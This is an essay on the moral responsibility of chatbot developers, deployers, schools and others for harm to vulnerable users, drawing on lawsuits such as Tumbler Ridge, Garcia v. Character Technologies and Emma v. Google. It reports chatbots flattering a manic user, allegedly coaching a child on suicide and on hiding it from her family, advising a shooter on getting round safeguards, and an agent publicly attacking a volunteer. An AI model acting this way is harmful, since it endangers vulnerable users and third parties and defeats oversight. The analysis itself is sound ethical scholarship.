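In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues work out what care chatbot companies owe by comparing them with novelists and video game makers. The title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide, as some young readers reportedly did after reading it. The argument rests on the modest principle that people are morally responsible for harm their actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk.

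Goethe chose every word of his novel, but once people had bought it he couldn't change their copies or see how they were reacting. Game developers can watch how players behave and change the game after release. Chatbot companies have the least control over the words, because each user helps to write the conversation, but Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them the least responsible. A company can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change its chatbot at any time. It can't predict a particular reply, but it can foresee kinds of harm, such as the chatbot encouraging self-harm in someone who mentions suicide.

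Voinea and colleagues add that companies make some of these harms more foreseeable by blurring the line between fiction and reality, which they call "leaky" fiction. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and a last page, a companion app looks like the apps people use to text their friends, retains what they told it last week and may write that it missed them. Voinea and colleagues suspect that companies do this for commercial reasons.

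Figures from OpenAI support the claim that a company has a great deal of control over how its model replies. On an automated test of difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave satisfactory replies 27% of the time, and an updated version scored 92% by late October. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show how much a company can change its model in ten weeks. Still, the company controls how often bad replies occur, and even the updated model failed in 9% of the hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. A single terrible reply is therefore weaker evidence of fault than a rate of terrible replies that the company could have lowered but didn't.

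The argument's weakness is that having "some control" doesn't determine how much blame a company deserves. One company might test its chatbot with psychiatrists, fix faults within days and miss one very unusual conversation, while another ignores complaints for a year. Both would have some control, and both could foresee the general kind of harm. Voinea and colleagues would reply that responsibility depends on taking reasonable steps, but they list fifteen possible measures, from disclaimers to external audits, without explaining how many are enough.

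A formula from negligence law can help. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The formula also roughly measures how bad the failure was, since skipping a cheap precaution against a likely and serious injury is worse than skipping an expensive one against a remote risk. Reading four letters and changing the app's instructions would have taken Ines's deployer a few days. The formula shouldn't be the whole test, because it would let a company leave a few fragile users unprotected whenever protecting them was expensive enough.

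The comparison with fiction has a different problem, which is that some users aren't pretending. Voinea and colleagues borrow the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that readers of fiction play a game of make-believe, as children do when they use a cup as a stethoscope. On Walton's account, people play such a game only if they consider themselves subject to its rules. This describes users who say that talking to a chatbot partner is like reading a romance, but not Chail, who thought he was talking to an angel. Someone who has lost the distinction between fiction and reality isn't pretending. Ines wasn't playing a game either when the app praised a battery she really had designed.

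Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that some users, such as children, are more likely to confuse fiction with reality. But the fiction theory explains nothing about these users, who are more like people who believe false advice. The paper's conclusion still holds, because foreseeability and control don't depend on whether the conversation is fiction. It is even stronger, because a company with millions of users can be sure that some of them don't know the story is invented, whereas a novelist can usually assume that readers do.

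Another worry is that companies will avoid monitoring if it makes harm foreseeable. Voinea and colleagues answer that a company can foresee some risks from the design alone. Any company that builds an affectionate, agreeable chatbot can expect some lonely people to become attached to it, even if no one reads their messages.

### Finding the users who need help

To take special care of users in crisis, a company has to find them, and most people aren't in crisis. Take OpenAI's 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These people may not all be in crisis, but suppose that they are and that nobody else is. Suppose too that a detector has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 90% of users in crisis, and 99% specificity, so it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. Among a million users:

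- 1,500 are in crisis, and the detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- 998,500 are not in crisis, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,985.

The share of flagged users who really are in crisis is:

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9%

So about seven of every eight alarms are false, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. This is because people who aren't in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the detector would flag about 13.6 million people a week, 12 million of them by mistake. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 28,000 full-time employees. The detector would still miss 180,000 users in crisis every week. Real detectors miss people too, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that harmful content sometimes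 got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

Raising the detector's specificity to 99.9% would help a great deal, because about 57% of flagged users would then be in crisis. Alternatively, adding a second check as accurate as the current detector would raise the share to 92% if the two made mistakes independently, but it would miss 19% of the users in crisis instead of 10%. However, two checks that read the same words are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and both could easily flag a novelist's murder scene.

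Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. For each user in crisis whom the detector flags, it flags 7.4 others by mistake, so a response is worthwhile if its benefit to each person in crisis is more than 7.4 times its harm to each of the others. Offering a helpline number or asking how someone is feeling easily meets that standard. Having the chatbot stop flattering the user meets it most easily, since a healthy inventor loses almost nothing if the app asks how the battery performed in tests. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to a more careful model. A company that has such a measure and doesn't use it can't cite false alarms as a defense.

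Intrusive responses usually fail the test if the detector is the only evidence. Sending the police to a user's home at night could terrify seven people for every one who needed help, and the person who did need it might never confide in anybody again. Closing the account takes away something the user may rely on. Before doing either, a company needs more evidence, such as a human reviewer's judgement or a stated plan. One sensible compromise is to let users choose a trusted contact in advance, a feature OpenAI was preparing in 2025. While she was well, Ines could have named her sister. A message to the sister would then have followed Ines's considered wishes, even if Ines objected on the ninth day.

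Even gentle responses can be hard to get right. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate its model's replies, any two of them agreed only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. It isn't careless to choose a reply that competent clinicians disagree about.

Detection also intrudes on everyone's privacy, because the detector has to process everyone's messages. The intrusion is fairly small if software reads a message, changes the reply and keeps nothing, but greater if the company keeps a record. OpenAI uses "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise risk across separate conversations, and its experts advised on how long the model should use this earlier context. Such a summary might save someone who hints at suicide on Monday and asks an innocent-sounding question on Thursday, but it also leaves a record of that person's crisis. People who fear that a company, a court or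 the police will read what they write may stop writing it, and those with the most to hide may be in the greatest danger. Companies should therefore keep such records only briefly, use them only for safety, and tell users plainly when a person may read their messages.

### Warning people outside the conversation

A user may also threaten someone else, and the company then has to consider a person who never agreed to use its product. The best-known legal case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they soon released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists who know,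 or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

A dissenting judge argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists, fewer would get treatment, and more people would die as a result. California law later narrowed the duty to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. That limit is practical, because a warning to a whole town would help nobody, but the moral case for it is weaker. If a man says he will kill someone on a train but hasn't chosen which passenger, the threat is just as serious, and the only difference is that the warning should go to the police.

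False alarms are a much bigger problem when screening for planned killings than for suicide, because very few users are planning to kill anyone. If one in a million is, the same detector would flag about 11,000 harmless users for each one with a real plan. No company could responsibly refer users to the police on the detector's flags alone, so a duty to warn has to depend on what human reviewers find.

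### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained the earlier decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. The company didn't refer it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, it discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account that its systems had missed.

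Families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. The allegations differ on how many employees were worried. Courthouse News reported an earlier claim of about a dozen, while a later report mentions two reviewers.

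Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's because ChatGPT played that role for some users. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In November the company asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. No decision had appeared by 5 December, so nobody has yet established that OpenAI was at fault.

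A legal duty to warn may depend on holding a therapist's licence, but the moral duty shouldn't. Therapists owe potential victims a warning because they know something the victims don't and can easily tell them, and the same may be true of an AI company. However, a therapist has training and meets the patient, while a company's reviewer may see only some messages from a stranger. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, suggests a better comparison. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, even though they have no therapeutic relationship with their customers. Canadian law imposed no such duty on AI companies when she wrote in May 2026.

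If investigators did find a credible threat, the company's threshold for alerting the police was too high. If they thought there was a one-in-twenty chance of a shooting, there might be nineteen unpleasant and unnecessary police visits for every massacre the police had a chance to prevent, and most of us would accept that. Requiring the danger to be imminent is particularly hard to defend. Imminence matters when the police are deciding whether to break down a door, but a warning is more useful when it arrives early. This criticism would be much weaker if the messages looked like fiction and the reviewers disagreed, which the full record should make clear.

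O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today, because a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing. That doesn't prove the earlier decision was careless, since companies ought to improve their rules. But she also wrote that the company had started revising its criteria several months before her letter. If the looser criteria applied before the shooting, OpenAI should have used them to recheck the most serious accounts it had already banned. In March, Canada's minister similarly told Altman to reassess every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Rechecking everything would mean people reading more private messages, most of them probably harmless, so it would be easier to justify starting with accounts that reviewers had already found alarming.

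A warning might not have prevented the shooting. The police could have visited in June, found no grounds to act and left, and much could have changed in the eight months before the attack. That affects how much of the harm we can attribute to OpenAI's silence, but not whether the company should have warned the police.

Banning the account was also a poor substitute for warning someone who could have intervened. The ban enforced the company's terms and stopped further harmful conversations on that account, but Van Rootselaar opened another account.

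The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes reports in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI may be at fault even if it had no duty to call the police, because a company's duty to prevent its product from encouraging violence doesn't depend on a duty to warn. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". Van Rootselaar was therefore a vulnerable user as well as a danger to others, and better care for her might also have protected other people.

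OpenAI also argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. Voinea and colleagues' comparison shows why this analogy is weak as a moral defence. A chatbot company can sometimes see that a particular user is planning violence and change the chatbot's replies, which an author can't do for a reader. A right to publish something also doesn't show that publishing it was blameless, and the analogy doesn't cover a company's failure to call the police, because that isn't publishing.

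### Rules that name vulnerable people

Legislators have begun to write some of these duties into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

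Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm, which avoids much of the dispute about manipulation. The word "exploit" is harder to apply. If Ines had lived in the EU, her lasting disorder would plausibly have counted as a disability, but the deployer could say that its app flattered everybody and didn't take advantage of her illness in particular. The list also has the faults of other lists of groups. It may leave out a healthy, comfortably-off widower in the first week of grief, though a different part of Article 5 bans some manipulative techniques whoever the target is.

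California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they made crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol for suicidal users, and operators must remind adults too, every three hours, that they aren't talking to a person.

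These measures are gentle enough to make sense even with many false alarms, but they may do little for someone who is deluded. A man who believes that a company has imprisoned his conscious companion might take the reminder as proof. And since the protocol concerns suicide and self-harm, Ines's app could have followed the Californian rules exactly while telling her that she had never been sharper. Breaking such a rule is good evidence of carelessness, because the company had a clear legal duty, but following it is much weaker evidence of care, particularly for a company that has received complaints about a danger the rule doesn't cover.

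### When a company should withdraw its product

Voinea and colleagues treat withdrawing a product as the most that reasonable care can require. If a chatbot keeps producing grave harm in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts to fix it, the company has to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits and the safer alternatives. If it isn't, the company should delay the release, restrict the product or take it off the market. A few deaths among millions of users don't automatically make the risk unacceptable, because the product may also prevent deaths. But the benefits can justify the risk only if a safer version couldn't provide them. For example, a chatbot can comfort a user at night by listening to him, without agreeing that his family is against him.

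Withdrawing a feature can itself hurt people. DiPaola and Calo give an example in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika, largely to protect children, and the company responded by switching off erotic conversation for everyone. Some adults who had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots were so distressed that Replika posted suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for users who had come to rely on it. In Mackenzie's terms, this was a pathogenic vulnerability that the remedy made worse.

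Users' dependence on a dangerous product is a reason to withdraw it carefully, by closing it to new users first, giving existing users notice and changing it gradually. A sudden stop is justified only when the danger is urgent enough to outweigh the distress that stopping would cause. Dependence can't justify keeping the product on sale forever, because a company could then protect itself from closure by making its users more attached.

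A company can also withdraw a product from some of its users. Character.AI, whose customers talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Age is a crude measure of vulnerability, but children as a group have a good claim to protection, and the restriction ends when they turn 18. Excluding adults with a diagnosis would be much harder to defend, since many of them are well and would learn to hide their diagnosis from the app.

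The four letters gave Ines's deployer a reason to fix the app, but probably not yet a reason to withdraw it. The deployer could have tested how the app responded to signs of mania and stopped it from praising people who wrote that they had given up their medication and hardly slept. If the app had still encouraged manic users after that, and the deployer couldn't reliably identify them, it should have stopped selling the app as a friend to anyone.

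## Locating fault among developers, deployers and others

The deployer of Ines's app should have acted on the four letters. Its managers might reply that they only gave a name and some instructions to a model that another company had already trained to flatter people. The developer might reply that it had never heard of Ines or the four families. Both replies could be true, but if both were accepted as excuses, nobody would be to blame for nine days of praise.

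### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is to blame for a bad one. Thompson thought we should ask what each person contributed, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, as we would if they had acted alone. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual has to answer for it.

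Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, list three other familiar obstacles: companies attribute the harm to a bug, blame a scapegoat, or profit from a product while disclaiming responsibility for it. They also argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could be held to account. They applied twenty diagnostic questions based on this idea to OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out long tasks by itself, and found 17 of the 20 conditions they were looking for. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

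But somebody was running it, and that person may well deserve blame even if nobody can identify them. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that people can change these arrangements, so anyone who knowingly sets up one where nobody can be traced may be at fault for doing so.

Both companies behind Ines's app are easy to identify, but fault is harder to assign because the deployer had the letters while the developer could retrain the model. This division of work is normal, but it creates a duty to share information. The deployer should have told the developer about the letters, and the developer should have asked its customers to report such things. A company can't use ignorance as an excuse when it could have learned the facts by sending an email.

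### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory comes to behave in ways its maker can't predict and its operator can't control. So neither of them is responsible for what it does, and the machine isn't either. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the harm they do.

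This describes today's chatbots poorly. A typical chatbot's underlying model stays the same until the company updates it. Memory changes its replies from one week to the next, but the company chose to add memory and can remove it. The company also chose what to reward in training. It couldn't have predicted the sentence about the sister's envy, but it could have foreseen flattery in general. Similarly, we blame a man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead even if he couldn't have known whom it would bite.

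If nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm, then nobody is to blame, whether the harm comes from an AI system or from a bridge that collapses for a reason unknown to engineers at the time. This excuse no longer applies once the same harm has happened several times. A company might have been honestly surprised when its chatbot reinforced the delusions of the first users, but it should have expected the fifth case.

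Matthias's argument is stronger for models that developers release for anyone to download. Suppose a lonely man runs one on his own computer and instructs it to adore him. The developer can't see the conversations or change his copy, so by the fifth month perhaps nobody else could have stopped what it is telling him. But the developer decided to train and release the model, and it had reason to test more carefully first because it knew the release couldn't be undone.

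### Who made which decisions

The developer decides what to reward in training, whether to provide memory, how the model behaves by default, how strong a sign of danger triggers a safeguard, and when to release the model. The deployer decides whom the app is for, what character it plays, how to check users' ages, how to advertise it, and who responds to a user in trouble or a worried relative. A company that does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, makes all these decisions and can't blame another company for them.

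When the developer and deployer are separate companies, investigators could help separate their contributions by running Ines's conversation through the developer's model without the deployer's instructions. If the model still called her battery brilliant, much of the fault probably lies in the training. If it responded sensibly, the deployer's instructions to act as a devoted friend are the likelier cause. The training and the instructions may well have made each other's effects worse.

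Sometimes a written policy shows that the developer chose to allow the harmful behavior. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, discusses an internal Meta policy, revealed by Reuters, that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta apparently later withdrew the wording. If a chatbot flirted with a child while the policy was in force, Meta couldn't call it an unpredictable accident of training.

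Users, parents and clinicians can also be at fault. On some apps, users write the characters that other users talk to. Someone who writes a gloomy vampire for fun can't see who talks to it and bears little blame. Someone who writes a "therapist" that tells people to avoid real doctors is much more to blame, and so is a company that leaves the character up after complaints. Parents can be at fault if they ignore clear signs of danger, but they often can't see what their child is typing. A psychiatrist who never asks about chatbots may miss something important. A psychiatrist who recommends a companion app to a patient with bipolar disorder bears more responsibility, and ought to find out how the app responds to mania.

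For Ines, the possibilities look like this:

| Party | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That a model trained partly on users' ratings would flatter people, some of them ill | Tested for flattery and reduced it, warned deployers, asked them to report harm |
| Deployer's managers | That the app could encourage manic users, since four families had written | Changed the app's instructions, told the developer, had someone read complaints for danger |
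| Deployer's support staff | The same, if they read the letters properly | Passed the letters to someone who could act |
| Ines, before she became ill | That stopping her medication might bring on mania | Told her doctor and sister, arranged for someone to take her keys |
| Her sister | That Ines was ill and might do something rash | Called a doctor, or taken the keys if she lived nearby |
| Her psychiatrist | That she might stop her medication, as many patients do | Asked about it, and agreed a plan with her for a relapse |

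Ines's sister saw the danger most clearly but could do little about it, and the app undermined the one thing she is known to have tried. The developer was best able to reduce the flattery, but it knew nothing about Ines. Only the deployer had both a specific warning and an easy remedy, so the case against it is the strongest. The case against the developer depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether it tested the model on people showing signs of mania and what it told its customers about the results.

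### Whether the chatbot itself can be to blame

Ines's sister might be angriest with the app. Altehenger and Menges argue in *The point of blaming AI systems* that it can make sense to blame an AI system even if it isn't blameworthy. They have in mind systems that act on something like beliefs and goals, which is a low standard, since toddlers also meet it.

Their argument depends on what blame is for. They doubt that blame can give an AI system what it deserves, because it probably doesn't hurt the system, and they don't think hurting the guilty is valuable anyway. But blaming someone can also be a protest, show a victim that we are on their side, start a discussion about what went wrong, and lead us to stop relying on whoever let us down. Much of this works even if the target can't respond. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and doing so helps the living think about right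 and wrong. So the sister's blame serves a purpose if she calls the app a disgrace and deletes it.

The app, unlike the slaveholders, may not deserve blame, but Altehenger and Menges argue that undeserved blame is wrong mainly because it hurts its target, and blame doesn't hurt a machine. Blaming the app could still hurt other people by drawing attention away from the company. Altehenger and Menges acknowledge this danger and claim only to have found one reason for blaming AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, considers the danger serious, because the more we treat these systems as human, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility.

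For chatbots, that danger should usually be reason enough to blame the deployer rather than the app. The sister can protest, show solidarity and start a discussion just as well by blaming the deployer, which can also apologise, explain itself and fix the app. Blaming the app makes most sense in the moment, as when a friend reads one of its replies over Ines's shoulder and says, "That's a horrible thing to tell you."

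### Companies and the people who work for them

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reject the view, held by some people, that blaming a company is just shorthand for blaming its staff. They argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this is wrong partly because a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers at the deployer agree to change the app if the danger to manic users is serious and the proposed fix would work. Asha thinks both are true. Ben thinks the danger is serious but the fix wouldn't work. Carla thinks the fix would work but the danger isn't serious.

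If the three managers vote on the change itself, it loses by two to one. But two of the three think the danger is serious, and two think the fix would work. So by majority vote, the company holds that the danger is serious, that the fix would work, and that it shouldn't use the fix. No manager holds that combination of views. To be consistent, the company has to adopt at least one view that most of its managers reject, so its views can't simply be theirs added together.

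List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge which is which, and controls what it does. A company with working procedures can meet these conditions. They add that if we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that the group did harm and nobody was at fault.

The usual objection to blaming a company is that it can't feel guilt and that any penalty falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. That is a good reason to be careful with penalties, but blame can take other forms. Altehenger and Menges describe the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a ferry company whose accident kills many passengers. We may stop trusting the company and revoke its licence, and Scanlon counts this withdrawal of trust as a kind of blame. Withdrawing trust would also be a fitting response to a company that sold Ines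 a friend and ignored the letters.

MacCarthy goes further and would make a company liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. He also dismisses disclaimers, comparing them to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and drivers shouldn't rely on them. His liability rule is sensible for deciding who should pay, but too strict for assigning blame, since even a careful company's chatbot sometimes fails.

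Even when the company is to blame, an employee is also to blame if they knew about the danger, or should have, and had a reasonable chance to do something about it. A support worker who handles two hundred messages a day, using a form with no safety category, is hardly to blame for filing a letter as product feedback. The manager who designed the form is more to blame, especially if staff had complained about it. An engineer who warned about the danger and was overruled may have done enough. If OpenAI's public relations team overruled the investigators who wanted to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as the plaintiffs allege, most of the individual blame belongs to that team.

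### Doing a wrong and contributing to one

People often say that a company was complicit in what its user did. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use "complicit" only for people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, not for people who carry out a wrong together. To be complicit, you must act voluntarily and know, or be in a position to know, that your act will contribute to the wrong. You don't have to want the wrong to happen.

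One example of complicity is the aid agencies that fed refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled those camps and grew stronger from the aid. The agencies contributed to wrongs even though they hated the killers' aims. They may still have been right to stay, because refugees would otherwise have starved. So complicity counts against an act without always making it wrong. How much it counts depends on how bad the wrong is, how important the contribution was, how much the contributor knew, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's aims.

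If Ines only breaks her own back, she wrongs nobody, so the deployer can't be complicit in a wrong of hers. It is still at fault for carelessly exposing an ill woman to danger. If she hits the cyclist, the deployer may also have contributed to a wrong she did. But the worse her mania was, the less clear it is that she did anything blameworthy, and the harder the charge of complicity is to state. It would be perverse if the severity of her illness helped the deployer, so it is usually better to start with what the deployer itself did wrong and treat complicity as an extra charge.

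The developer could be at fault in both ways. It would commit its own wrong if it released a model that it should have known would flatter people in a manic episode. It would not be complicit in the deployer's carelessness if it rented out that model with no reason to distrust the deployer, but it probably would be if it heard about the letters and kept renting out the model without asking any questions.

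### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to design choices including a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". If the app did build such a profile, the company would find it harder to say that it couldn't have known a child was in trouble.

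On 21 May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so the judge did not decide who was at fault.

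The judge let Garcia argue both that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and that it had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The first claim concerns what Google itself did and the second concerns its contribution to what another company did, which is roughly the distinction Lepora and Goodin draw. Google said that it was entirely separate from Character Technologies and had no part in designing or managing the app.

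According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the families sued Google because of its ties to the startup after hiring the founders in 2024. But the hiring took place that August, six months after Sewell died, so it can't have contributed to his death. A moral case against Google has to rest on what it did before he died. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to the app's development. If it did so after its own researchers had warned about the danger of such chatbots, it would bear a lot of blame. It would bear almost none merely for having once employed the people who later built the app.

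No court will now decide this in Garcia's case, because she has reached a settlement with the company, both founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 shows the agreement, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court documents do not include the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. A settlement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may pay to avoid a trial even if it is innocent, or to keep its emails private if it is guilty.

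*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. A bankrupt company is no less to blame for what it did, but it may be unable to compensate anyone or change its behaviour, which is a practical reason to identify the people who ran it as well. If the company was at fault, they still are too, to the extent that they knew about the danger and could have acted.

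### The school laptop case

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina, whom court papers call Emma, sued Google over conversations she had with its AI on a school laptop. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that the school had blocked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, but Emma could still use Google's search engine, which has AI built in. The suit has moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

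EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) sets out the allegations made by the family's lawyers. Emma had no history of mental illness. A chatbot called AI Mode appeared in her search results without her looking for it, and she began using it heavily in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it and had become convinced that she had several severe disorders. It allegedly helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. Her parents intervened in time, and she is now in therapy. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm.

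A school that hands out laptops is a deployer, since it offers the software to children and often requires them to use it. It should find out which AI systems pupils can reach, turn off those it considers unsafe, tell parents which ones remain available, and make sure warnings reach someone who will act on them. Emma's school had done part of this by blocking two chatbots and installing monitoring software, so it had evidently foreseen some danger.

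It is less clear whether the school could have blocked AI Mode. Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that school administrators had complained that Google's system didn't let them disable it. Google says that it gives schools control over classroom technology. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that Los Angeles disabled AI Mode for its students, but only at the start of the next school year. This doesn't prove that Emma's school could have done so the previous winter. The school could have turned off search altogether, but that would have seriously disrupted every pupil's schoolwork. If Google gave the school no narrower option, then Google was the real deployer of AI Mode and bore most of the responsibility for making it safe for children.

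Google had also received a public warning about young users. In May 2025 a coalition asked it to stop releasing Gemini to children under 13, according to EPIC's *Advocates and child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI chatbot* (2025). Emma was slightly older and used a different product, but the general danger was the same.

If the lawyers are right, the school's clearest failure was not updating who received alerts from its monitoring software. On 17 March the software flagged a document titled "Funeral". News reports say that the school then warned the parents. The lawyers say that the software was misconfigured and sent the alert to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, and that the former counsellor contacted them. Updating the list takes minutes, and a missed alert could lead to a child's death. The mistake seems to have done no harm this time, but only because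 a former employee was still paying attention. The school is easier to excuse for missing the three months of conversations, since Google allegedly doesn't let schools see full records of what students write to its AI.

Emma's parents seem to have had even less chance to prevent the harm, because they didn't know she could use an AI system at school. In a separate privacy case, Google argued that it didn't need parents' consent to collect pupils' data because schools had consented, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). Whatever the legal merits of that argument, a school that consents in place of parents takes on a moral duty to look into what it is agreeing to as a careful parent would. It can do that only if the company explains what it is adding and lets the school refuse. Google has not always done so. It switched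 on Gemini in its Classroom software for schools that already allowed the Gemini app, and several administrators learned about it only afterwards, as Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports.

In November 2026 Google announced that it would turn off search for pupils unless their school system also opted in to AI. This makes the decision more clearly the school system's, and a system that opts in can no longer say that a chatbot appeared without its knowledge. But Google decided that school systems couldn't have search without AI, so it shares responsibility for what happens when they opt in.

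## Dividing the blame

If the family's allegations are true, Google can fairly say that Emma's school should have kept its list of alert contacts up to date, and the school can fairly say that Google put a chatbot into a search engine that pupils needed for their work. Each may hope that the other's fault reduces its own, but that would happen only if the blame for a harm were a fixed amount to be divided among the parties.

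### Whether blame comes in a fixed amount

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, and that bringing in another responsible person doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If they had to share a fixed amount of responsibility, each would have half as much as a lone assassin, and an assassin could halve his guilt by hiring a partner.

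The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this mistake the "pie fallacy". On his view, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about the person, the outcome and the connection between the two. The relevant facts are how much the person's act contributed, how much control they had and what they could have foreseen.

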